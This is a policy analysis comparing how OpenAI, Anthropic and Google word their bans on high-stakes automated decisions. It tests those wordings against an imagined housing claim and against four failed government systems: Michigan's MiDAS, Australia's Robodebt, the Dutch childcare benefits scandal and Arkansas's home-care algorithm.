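# Defining High-Stakes Automated Decisions So That AI Contracts Can Prohibit Them

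## What AI suppliers prohibit now, and the words they leave undefined

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes entirely or mostly by itself. Governments have used software for decades to calculate pensions, flag tax returns and rank housing applications. Many now use general-purpose AI models for similar work, and the companies that sell the models set conditions on their use. The supplier is the company that provides a model and writes or negotiates the limits on its use. The customer is the body that uses the model under the contract, often a government agency. A use restriction is a contract term or policy that prohibits the customer from using the model in certain ways.

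OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest suppliers, all restrict the use of their models for high-stakes decisions. A workable definition of that phrase is a decision that seriously affects an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status, livelihood or access to essential services. The suppliers' wordings differ from this definition and from one another, and some include no definition.

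The best-known wording dates from 28 February 2026, when OpenAI announced terms for running its models on classified systems of the US Department of War (the Pentagon). *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". Two concern mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, over which the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic. The third, which OpenAI added itself, prohibits using its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions (e.g. systems such as 'social credit')". OpenAI explained at some length why it expected the lines on surveillance and weapons to hold, but gave no such explanation for the third. The contract clause it signed is also narrower than the third red line, covering only decisions for which law or department policy already requires a human approver.

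The only example, "social credit", doesn't make clear whether the term covers ordinary decisions such as refusing a visa or a benefit. The phrase usually refers to Chinese schemes that rate people or firms by their conduct. OpenAI had already forbidden this kind of rating in its general policy for customers, which barred "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior", with no exception for cases that a human reviews.

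Without a definition, people have described the prohibition differently. Two days before the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that "humans should remain in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the same line as a ban on "critical decision-making", which would cover much of what a defence ministry does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* described it as a ban on high-stakes automated systems "that track behavior". The difference between Altman's memo and the published line matters most, because the memo's wording lets an agency automate a high-stakes decision if it keeps a person in the loop, while the published wording prohibits automating one at all. Whether the two differ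 in practice depends on whether a decision that an official has approved still counts as automated.

### One claim, from data to appeal

Following one decision through an office helps show what the various wordings cover. Suppose a woman who has lost her cleaning job applies to a county for housing assistance.

The office starts with data from payslips, bank statements and a tax authority feed. A model may already be used at this stage to read figures off a photographed payslip. A model then produces a score or a summary. It rates the claim at 82 out of 100 for risk of overpayment, or it condenses sixty pages of file into one paragraph that describes a cousin's repayment of an old loan as "possible undeclared income". The next step is a recommendation to refuse the claim, which a caseworker sees on a screen and either signs off or declines to. Software then executes the decision by sending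 the letter and blocking the payment. If the woman appeals, somebody has to look at the file again and may well begin with the same summary.

The refusal is an adverse decision, meaning one that takes something from a person, denies them something, or burdens them. The mistake behind it began in the summary. A caseworker who reads only that paragraph cannot find out about the cousin, however careful she is. A use restriction that applies only at sign-off therefore depends on what the caseworker can see and whether she has time to look.

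### OpenAI's move from "decisions" to "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October of that year, barred the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". It listed thirteen such areas, including housing, migration, law enforcement and essential government services. OpenAI did not define "high-stakes", "automation" or "human review". In the housing claim, an office breaches this rule only if it lets the software refuse people without a caseworker's sign-off. The policy sets no rules for how the caseworker should treat the score and the summary.

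The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, replaces "decisions" with "actions". Actions include decisions, submissions, transactions and any "other steps that materially affect" a person's safety, rights, use of essential services, or similarly important interests. The list of areas now begins with "such as", so the policy can also cover areas it does not name.

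This widens the rule, which now covers executing a transaction in its own right, such as blocking the payment. It also covers submissions, such as when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) files a referral to the fraud unit. It is less clear whether the rule covers the risk score. If a score of 82 sends the claim to a queue for six weeks, and the rent falls due in the meantime, the score looks like a step that materially affects the woman's access to housing. An agency's lawyer could reply that the queue caused the delay and the score was only advice, and nothing in the policy settles which reading is correct.

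The revision kept the words "without human review". OpenAI still does not define who must review a decision, when, or with what information, or whether one signature can cover a batch of four hundred refusals. Its other texts use different wording but do not settle these questions. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, forbid automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement", which is looser because a person who only uploads the file is involved. In a letter to Amnesty International dated 12 May, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long prohibited such automation "without appropriate human review", but the clause then in force did not include the word "appropriate".

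OpenAI came closest to addressing the problem in its July 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, in which it declines to support systems that "make or automatically trigger decisions" that bear directly on a particular person's liberty, legal status, safety or rights, or that deny the person essential services. The word "trigger" covers systems in which the model only produces a number. If any score above 80 suspends a payment, the agency can say that the model decided nothing, but the score still triggered the suspension. OpenAI also gives examples that resemble real administrative acts, such as an automated determination that somebody meets the legal standard for arrest or for denial of services.

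The principles also acknowledge that human reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time or attention to assess its outputs, or be unable to understand what it is doing. OpenAI therefore commits to considering not only "whether a human is nominally in the loop" but also whether the system lets that person exercise real judgment while the decision is being made.

This promise concerns OpenAI's own deliberations, however, and sets no standard that a customer could breach. Where the risk of empty review is significant, OpenAI says it will help the government partner understand the risk and will design better tools. The test is still whether human judgment is "appropriate", and OpenAI expects the meaning of that word to emerge from past applications, as in case law. It promises to share those applications inside the company but makes no such promise to customers or to the people affected by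 the decisions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies its principles to national security and law enforcement work, including the existing Pentagon contract, and describes the February red lines as consistent with them. The principles briefly mention "other high-consequence government settings", but a county housing office is probably covered only by the general policy, which uses the phrase "human review" without elaboration. If so, OpenAI's most careful wording on the denial of essential services does not apply to many of the offices that make those decisions.

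### Anthropic regulates the recommendation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies its rules one stage earlier, at the recommendation. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November, attaches duties to a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in any of eleven areas. One is public benefits, which includes determining eligibility, setting the amount, and suspending or ending payments. Before anyone uses such a recommendation to implement a decision, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it, "with the authority to change or modify it". Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence where the law requires one. That person remains responsible for the result. The claimant must be told that AI played a part.

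In the housing claim, then, the caseworker must know housing law well enough to judge the recommendation, and her manager cannot forbid her to depart from it. Anthropic's policy is more specific about the reviewer's competence and authority than the other general policies. But it does not define "meaningfully" or require that the reviewer have the underlying file or a minimum amount of time.

Anthropic's requirements exclude "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation, so they don't cover the paragraph that described a loan repayment as undeclared income. They probably don't cover the risk score either, because for public benefits they include only determining eligibility or amount, whereas for credit they expressly include producing a creditworthiness assessment. A model that applies a fixed rule or formula without exercising judgment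 about the individual is also exempt, even though a wrong formula can quickly lead to many refusals.

The exemption for wholly favourable recommendations seems well judged. Where the law allows it, the office may act on Claude's recommendation without human review if it is wholly favourable to the person, such as one to grant or continue a benefit. A human must review everything else, including partial approvals and reduced amounts. This focuses review on the decisions that could harm people, though harder cases may still be left waiting if the system approves quickly and refuses slowly.

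The same document treats criminal justice differently. Anthropic's customers may not use its models to "make or suggest decisions" on whether to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute or sentence someone, or on early release. The ban applies even if a qualified person reviews the output. The word "suggest" extends it to recommendations that an official would consider before deciding.

These rules are defaults, and Anthropic says it may sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. The published policy is therefore only a rough guide to what a particular agency has agreed to.

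Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports the company's position that the high-risk duties stay the same. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the policy was reorganized from seven broad categories into eleven named areas. He also notes that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the earlier wording had it act when it learned of one.

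For a government office, the change looks like more than a clarification. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had limited the high-risk duties to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, so a tool that only a caseworker sees could plausibly have been exempt. The duties now apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation, no matter who reads it first.

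### Google asks for supervision

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, is the oldest of the current texts and the shortest on the subject. It forbids customers to automate decisions in high-risk domains, such as social welfare, housing and employment, if the decision has a "material detrimental impact" on somebody's rights and the system runs "without human supervision". "Detrimental" confines the rule to adverse decisions, much as Anthropic's exemption does. "Supervision" is looser than "review", because a manager who watches a dashboard while the system refuses a thousand claims is supervising it in the ordinary sense, even if she opens none of the files.

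The exception for supervised decisions was a later addition. An older wording survives in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, the terms for a set of its medical models. In a list of ways to misinform people, it bars automated decisions in domains that affect "material or individual rights or well-being", with no exception for human involvement. Yet in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the notice that accompanied the rewrite, Google said it was introducing no new policies and leaving enforcement unchanged. Either Google had always read an unwritten exception into the older rule, or it did not regard adding one as a change. These two readings give customers opposite answers about whether the older text allows a planned system that makes such decisions under human supervision.

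Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Most agencies would say that about their own programmes.

The table sets the texts against the housing claim.

| Text | Stage at which it applies | What lets the office proceed | Main words without a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, red line, February 2026 | Unclear | Nothing, if the decision counts as automated | "high-stakes", "automated" |
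| OpenAI, usage policy, October 2025 | Sign-off | Human review | "high-stakes", "human review" |
| OpenAI, national security principles, July 2026 (if they applied) | Any output that makes or triggers the refusal | Appropriate human judgment and accountability | "appropriate" |
| OpenAI, usage policy, November 2026 | Sign-off and execution, arguably the score | Human review | "materially", "human review" |
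| Anthropic, usage policy, November 2026 | Recommendation, before the office acts on it | Meaningful review by a qualified person with authority to change it, plus disclosure | "meaningfully" |
| Google, prohibited use policy, December 2024 | The refusal, with supervision possible at any point | Human supervision | "material", "supervision" |

These limits mostly don't apply to the data stage. If a model misreads a payslip, the error is passed on as part of the analysis. A model that rejected the woman's appeal would be making a new adverse decision, so the same rules would apply again. Anthropic covers this expressly, since its areas include recommending the outcome of an administrative matter. No supplier makes the claimant's ability to appeal a condition of use.

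### The decision, the stakes and the machine's part

Any ban on high-stakes automated decisions has to define the decision, the stakes and the machine's part in the result. The current texts define the stakes best, though not very well.

Some suppliers define the stakes by area, some by effect, and most by a mix of the two. Areas are easy to check but crude, since a change of address and an eviction both fall under "housing". Effects are closer to what matters, but those definitions rely mostly on the word "material", which nobody has clarified with a number or an example. Small differences in wording can decide whether a case is covered. OpenAI's principles cover the "denial" of essential services, so they might not cover a forty per cent cut in the woman's assistance. Anthropic avoids that result by naming the amount of a benefit as well as eligibility for it.

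The decision itself is hard to define because offices seldom make just one. By the time a refusal letter goes out, a person or system has already flagged the claim, moved it to another queue and frozen an interim payment. A ban that covers only the letter would miss the freeze, which may have done the damage, while a ban that covers every step would also prohibit software that translates the claimant's tenancy agreement. OpenAI's "other steps" is closer to the broad reading, and Anthropic's "recommendation" falls between the two. Neither company explains how to treat a series of small steps that together leave only one likely outcome.

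The machine's part in the decision causes most of the trouble, because suppliers define it indirectly, by what a person must do. They forbid the use unless a person reviews, supervises or is involved, but let the customer decide what those words mean.

The caseworker in the county office might get 420 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day, or one a minute. Her screen shows the claimant's name, the word "refuse", the reason "possible undeclared income" and a button marked "approve". The bank statements are two menus away, and she clicks the button without opening them. Under either version of OpenAI's usage policy, the office can say that a human reviewed the refusal and produce a log with her name and the time as proof. Google's supervision requirement is even easier to meet. Under Anthropic's policy, the office would point out that she is trained and may change any recommendation. A supplier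 that objected would have to argue about what "meaningfully" means, while the customer controlled all the evidence.

This is nominal review, human approval that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Real review requires a person with the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different result. Laws often call this meaningful human involvement, and some define it in more detail than the suppliers do. Of the four requirements, only authority and knowledge appear in any supplier's general policy. The caseworker has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but she lacks the information and the time. Anthropic's rule that the reviewer remains responsible may make her position worse, since it makes her responsible for how the cousin's loan was handled when she had only one minute with a summary.

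The general policies also do not require figures that might expose the problem. A customer need not report its override rate (the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject) or test whether reviewers catch seeded errors (deliberately wrong outputs placed among real cases).

Some of this vagueness is defensible in a general policy, which has to cover hospitals, landlords and ministries at once. A minute of human review may be plenty for a routine insurance query but is far too little for refusing a benefit. OpenAI's idea of building up precedents would be a reasonable way to handle that variety if customers could read them. Vagueness is much harder to defend in a contract negotiated with one agency, because the parties know which decisions are at issue and who will sign them, and can describe what the reviewer will see on screen if they want to.

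There are five main views on what such a contract should prohibit. The narrowest ban would cover only decisions that a machine makes alone, which European law calls solely automated decisions, so the caseworker's click might be enough to exempt the refusal. Others would exempt a decision only if the human review is real, which would require the county to give the caseworker the file and the time to read it. A third group would apply a weight test, treating the refusal as automated if the model's output largely settled it, whoever signed. Some would bar certain uses outright, as Anthropic does for suggestions about whom to arrest, because they think no signature makes those uses acceptable. Others hold that legislatures and courts, rather than suppliers, should set the limits on public power, and that a supplier should sell under an all-lawful-purposes clause, which lets the government use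 a model for anything the law allows.

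## What the humans did in four state systems that failed

The five views disagree mainly about how much it matters that an official takes part in a decision. Four government systems that failed offer some evidence: Michigan's search for unemployment fraud, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch system behind the childcare benefits scandal, and the allocation of home care in Arkansas. All four predate general-purpose AI models, and two relied on arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. They are useful because they were simple enough for courts and inquiries to work out what the software did with a case and what staff could change.

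### Michigan: the same rules with and without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The most detailed account of how it worked is *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit five claimants filed against agency officials and contractors.

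MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. Claimants had ten days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and fourteen if they used the post. If a claimant missed the deadline, the software recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. The program could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The software then issued the notices and, if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The state next intercepted tax refunds and then took deductions from wages.

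The questionnaire gave claimants little chance to defend themselves. According to a 2019 federal appeals court ruling held by the Caselaw Access Project, the claimants' complaint alleged that the form did not explain why the agency suspected them. The first answer it offered for why they had claimed benefits was "I needed the money". Many people never saw the form because it went to online accounts they had stopped using.

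The mismatch often came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. The agency divided the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks, a practice it called income spreading. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. It put her overpayment at $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. This method would make a person who was out of work in April and found a job in June look as though she had hidden wages all spring.

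Staff took part in more of these cases than the early accounts suggested. The 2019 ruling, which had to accept the complaint's allegations as true, described a process in which "no human being took part". The case files later showed that employees had completed some stages. MiDAS logged the word "batch" beside each stage the software completed and an employee's name beside each stage a person completed. Employees could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire. But when they decided a case, they used the same "logic trees" (fixed sequences of rules) as the software, and under those rules an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud.

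The file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, has employees' names beside every entry but one in the relevant period. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived. In December 2014 she phoned and gave a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. Two weeks later it found that she had committed fraud. She said she learned of the finding when the IRS took her tax refund, and she won a late appeal in 2017. An employee who looked at the file could have seen that she had moved and that the earlier mail had come back, but the rules included no check for either.

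### How much difference the staff made

The agency later re-examined 62,784 of its own fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had settled alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in cases that the computer had opened and then referred to an investigator.

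| Stage of the agency's review | Computer alone | Staff had some part |
|---|---|---|
| Interim counts | Over 22,000 reviewed, 93% reversed | 14,454 reviewed, 47.5% reversed |
| Final count, August 2017 | 40,195 reviewed, 85% reversed | 22,589 reviewed, 44% reversed |

The final figure of 85 per cent is better to use than the famous 93 per cent because it covers nearly twice as many cases. The 2019 appeals ruling credited the 93 per cent figure to the state's Auditor General, but it came from the agency's own review.

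Findings with some staff involvement were therefore wrong about half as often as those without. But Michigan did not assign cases to investigators at random, and those referred may have been easier or harder than the rest, so staff involvement may not explain the difference. Controlled studies of reviewers are better evidence of how many errors people catch. Michigan still made roughly 9,900 wrongful findings of fraud in cases where staff were involved.

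Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributed 72 per cent of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. An examiner who followed that rule would still have reached the wrong result. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an examiner with time to telephone might have done at the start. Without the averaging cases, the reversals come to about 13 per cent of the staff-involved findings reviewed by that point. Much of the failure was therefore in the rule, and more diligent staff could not have corrected it without permission to depart from the rule.

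A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the people concerned had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. Those overpayments matter to the state's accounts, but they do not justify the fraud findings, because the accusation and the heavy penalties depended on intent.

The agency's categories also changed without explanation. In May 2017 it counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but by August the number was 22,589. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the claimants, but her file showed "batch" beside the deciding stages, which ran within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A contract that depends on whether a human took part would have to rely on records like these, which the customer keeps.

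### A design that made agreement easier

The agency had considered giving examiners a larger role. CSG Government Solutions, the project's consulting firm, proposed that MiDAS produce recommended decisions for an examiner to review. A case would go to a manager for approval only if the examiner disagreed with the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which employees hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants.

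This design would probably satisfy a contract that required only human review, and perhaps one that required the reviewer to have authority to change the result. But each time an examiner disagreed with the result, she would have to spend extra time and talk to her manager, and the office's leaders had been told that staff were too lenient. The agency automated the fraud findings instead, so there is no record of how the proposal would have worked.

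Some staff objected to the rules, with little success. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off automatic fraud findings around August 2015 after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a Labor Department official wrote that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud findings. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

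Outsiders had been warning about the problem for longer. In February 2016 FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the Auditor General's finding that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them. The agency then reviewed the cases that the computer had settled alone. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) records that the agency extended the review to cases with staff involvement only in January 2017, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had raised concerns about them. Without that pressure, there might be no 44 per cent figure.

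### What the Michigan courts made of it

In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS*, the contractors argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claims, so the claimants could not blame automation. They called automatic adjudication a "myth" because MiDAS used no artificial intelligence. Judge David Lawson replied that this missed the point, because employees and software alike had "automatically determined" fraud by applying rules that compelled the result. His reasoning is close to a weight test, although he was deciding only whether the claimants had suffered an injury that let them sue.

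Lawson later refused to let the claimants represent a wider class, and in 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials in the case. The court reasoned in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made those procedures unlawful. Claims against two contractors were still pending at that point.

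The state case was more successful. Grant Bauserman had protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency took his tax refund before accepting that he had done nothing wrong. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

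Few of the people MiDAS had accused qualified for the settlement. The agency reviewed fraud findings involving 49,910 people, but only 3,206 qualified, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station. The settlement repaid their losses of about $5.2 million in full and divided a further $3 million equally among them. Lawyers received about $6.6 million.

One reason was a filing deadline, which excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected before 9 March 2015. The other was that a person qualified only if the agency had issued the finding "initially through the Agency's auto-adjudication process" (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2023). Someone whom an examiner had wrongly found guilty of fraud under the same rules therefore did not qualify. Michigan has since banned by law fraud findings based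 solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies, but an examiner could still confirm the discrepancy and sign the finding.

### Australia: averaging without an official

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar calculation on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared in each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income.

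Suppose a student works full-time for ten fortnights, earns A$2,600 in each, or A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefit during that time. She then studies for the other sixteen fortnights of the year, truthfully reports earning nothing, and receives a A$500 benefit each fortnight. For simplicity, assume that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

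She has received A$8,000 and was entitled to all of it. Averaging turns her A$26,000 into A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no job. On an income of A$1,000, her benefit should fall by half of A$850, or A$425. Over sixteen fortnights, this produces a debt of A$6,800, even though every figure used and the arithmetic were correct.

The method wrongly assumed that earnings were steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours. It fits students especially poorly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People on benefits are more likely than most to have irregular work, so the method was least reliable for the group the department applied it to.

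An official could have discovered the mistake by asking the employer when the student had worked. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined mismatches individually and could seek payroll records before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the department instead sent the person a letter and used the average if she did not supply fortnightly figures. She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand those documents itself. The scheme left the investigation to individuals, who could not compel an employer to answer and whose former employer might have closed.

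This reversal of the burden of proof also hid the errors. A mistaken debt that nobody contested looked the same in the department's figures as a genuine one, and people fail to contest debts for many reasons, including illness and a change of address.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. That month it conceded in the Federal Court that such a debt against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. When the court approved a first class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said about 433,000 people had faced invalid debts totalling A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

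A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the law on calculating income. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The 2021 settlement had included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a further A$475 million to settle claims that drew on what the inquiry had uncovered.

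Some current supplier policies would not prevent a repeat. OpenAI's general policy would forbid an agency from automating such debts without human review, but Anthropic's exemption for fixed formulas would cover dividing annual income by 26. An agency could also satisfy a review requirement by showing an official the averaged and declared incomes, which would differ, and asking her to confirm that they do.

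### The Netherlands: choosing whom to examine

Dutch officials did examine files, and they had the authority to clear them. Parents in the Netherlands pay for private daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials then checked the highest-scoring ones. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

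The officials who opened these files reportedly were not told why the model had flagged each one. If so, an official could not tell whether a file had been flagged because an invoice was missing or because the parent was Moroccan. She did know that the application had been flagged as suspicious, and an official who starts with that suspicion may keep looking until she finds something.

The model's selection of files would have done harm even if officials had judged every file perfectly. Imagine two groups of 1,000 families, each with mistakes in 100 applications. The model sends officials 800 files from the first group and 50 from the second. Careful officials would find about 80 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. Every finding would be correct, yet families in the first group would be sixteen times as likely to face a demand for repayment. If the agency then trained the model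 on these findings, the results would seem to confirm that the first group was riskier.

The authorities made this much worse after a finding, often demanding the whole benefit back over small errors or missing paperwork. Some debts ran to six figures. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes suspended benefits, families pushed into poverty, separations and suicides. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud. Some of this harm came from human decisions rather than the model. People chose to read the repayment rules strictly, and some investigations began with officials' own suspicions about particular daycare agencies.

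Appeals also failed to correct the problem for years. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld rulings against many of the parents. *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reported that Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch data protection authority, later accused the court of discrimination. The judges reviewed one family's paperwork at a time, so they could not see the skewed pattern of selection, even though they had as much authority and knowledge as any reviewer could want.

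Persistent parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists exposed the affair, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020. The government resigned the following month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality data. Ministers acknowledged institutional racism in May 2022, but a court in The Hague ruled out a criminal case against the tax office, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). A court had already stopped another Dutch risk-scoring system, SyRI, in 2020.

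### Arkansas: the nurse and the formula

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people on low incomes to dress, wash and eat at home. A nurse visited each person before the state made its decision about their care. Until 2016 the nurse assessed the person and had discretion over the number of hours, up to 48 a week in one programme and 56 in another. The state then merged the two into a programme called ARChoices, took away the nurses' discretion and adopted an algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

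A nurse still asked the questions and entered the answers. The algorithm used those answers and the person's diagnosis to assign the person to one of several "resource utilization groups", which determined their hours. Most people could now receive fewer than 40 hours a week. They could get more only if they met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine. If a nurse saw that a man could not get out of bed alone and would be without help from Friday evening to Saturday noon, she could record his condition accurately but could not add any hours.

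The programme served about 8,800 people, many of whom lost hours of care. A group of them sued with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas, a free legal service, and their lawsuit exposed how the algorithm worked in practice. They alleged that the change had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state Supreme Court's 2017 decision. The court left in place a temporary order protecting them.

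In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the method for anybody until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the department's own account of the ruling, the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. Griffen did not forbid allocating care by formula, and the state was free to adopt the same method again with a better notice.

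Restoring the nurses' discretion was the obvious temporary fix, but federal officials would not allow it. The federal government pays much of the programme's cost and had approved it on the basis of the algorithm. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote in an email filed with the court that her agency would reject any "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", and that the state therefore could not use nurses' discretion to set hours. There is a serious case for that position, because discretion can mean that two people with the same needs receive different care when one nurse is more generous than the other, and a formula at least makes the difference visible. But in Arkansas, the rule that kept decisions consistent also stopped anyone from correcting a bad result.

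This complicates any contract that requires a reviewer with authority to change the outcome. The department could have signed such a clause in good faith and then found that its funder prohibited what the clause required. A supplier would need to ask about the customer's other legal obligations before relying on the customer's promise of review.

Griffen later held the department in contempt for trying to bring in new rules, but the state Supreme Court overturned that order in April 2019. By then the state had moved to another assessment tool, which also used a series of questions and an algorithm and led to another lawsuit. The plaintiffs said the department had broken federal rules by cutting or ending their care without continuing it during their appeals, according to KHOZ, a local radio station. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*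 (2023) reported that the department agreed in 2023 to pay that amount and change its procedures to settle a case over such cuts.

### Four patterns of human involvement

These cases show four patterns, and a use restriction that covers one can easily miss another. All four could occur in the county housing office.

**No human takes part** when software decides the case and carries out the result, as in Robodebt and most of the MiDAS findings. The housing office would fit this pattern if it automatically blocked a payment whenever the model recommended refusal. A ban on decisions without human review covers this pattern, unless the supplier exempts simple formulas.

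A **human is added without effect** when an official handles the case but applies the same rule to the same information, so the result hardly depends on her. Michigan's examiners were in this position when a claimant had not answered the questionnaire. The housing caseworker would be too if office policy required her to refuse every claim with "possible undeclared income" on the screen. Having an hour for each file would help only if she were allowed to question the rule or look for other evidence.

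When a human is **steered by selection**, the official makes a real judgment, but a machine has chosen whom the official judges. In the county office, a model would pick which tenants' bank statements to examine. A restriction on refusals would not cover that choice. OpenAI's wording on steps that "materially affect" a person might, but an agency could argue that an investigation affects nobody until it finds something. Individual files would not settle the argument. A supplier would need figures on whom the model selected and, for comparison, the results of checks on a random sample of everyone else.

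**The human only enters data.** A skilled person gathers the facts and the machine determines what follows from them. The Arkansas nurses spent time with each patient and knew far more about her needs than the caseworker with one minute per claim knows about her applicants, but they had no authority over the result. OpenAI's "human involvement" rule for ChatGPT Agent would arguably permit this arrangement. Anthropic's requirement that a reviewer be able to change the recommendation would rule it out, unless the customer had a second official sign after the nurse left, who had that authority but had never met the patient.

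## The view that only decisions made solely by machine should be barred

Under the narrowest of the five views, a contract would prohibit a high-stakes decision only when no person takes part in it. In the county housing office, the ban would cover software that refuses a claim and sends the letter overnight, but not a refusal that the caseworker approves.

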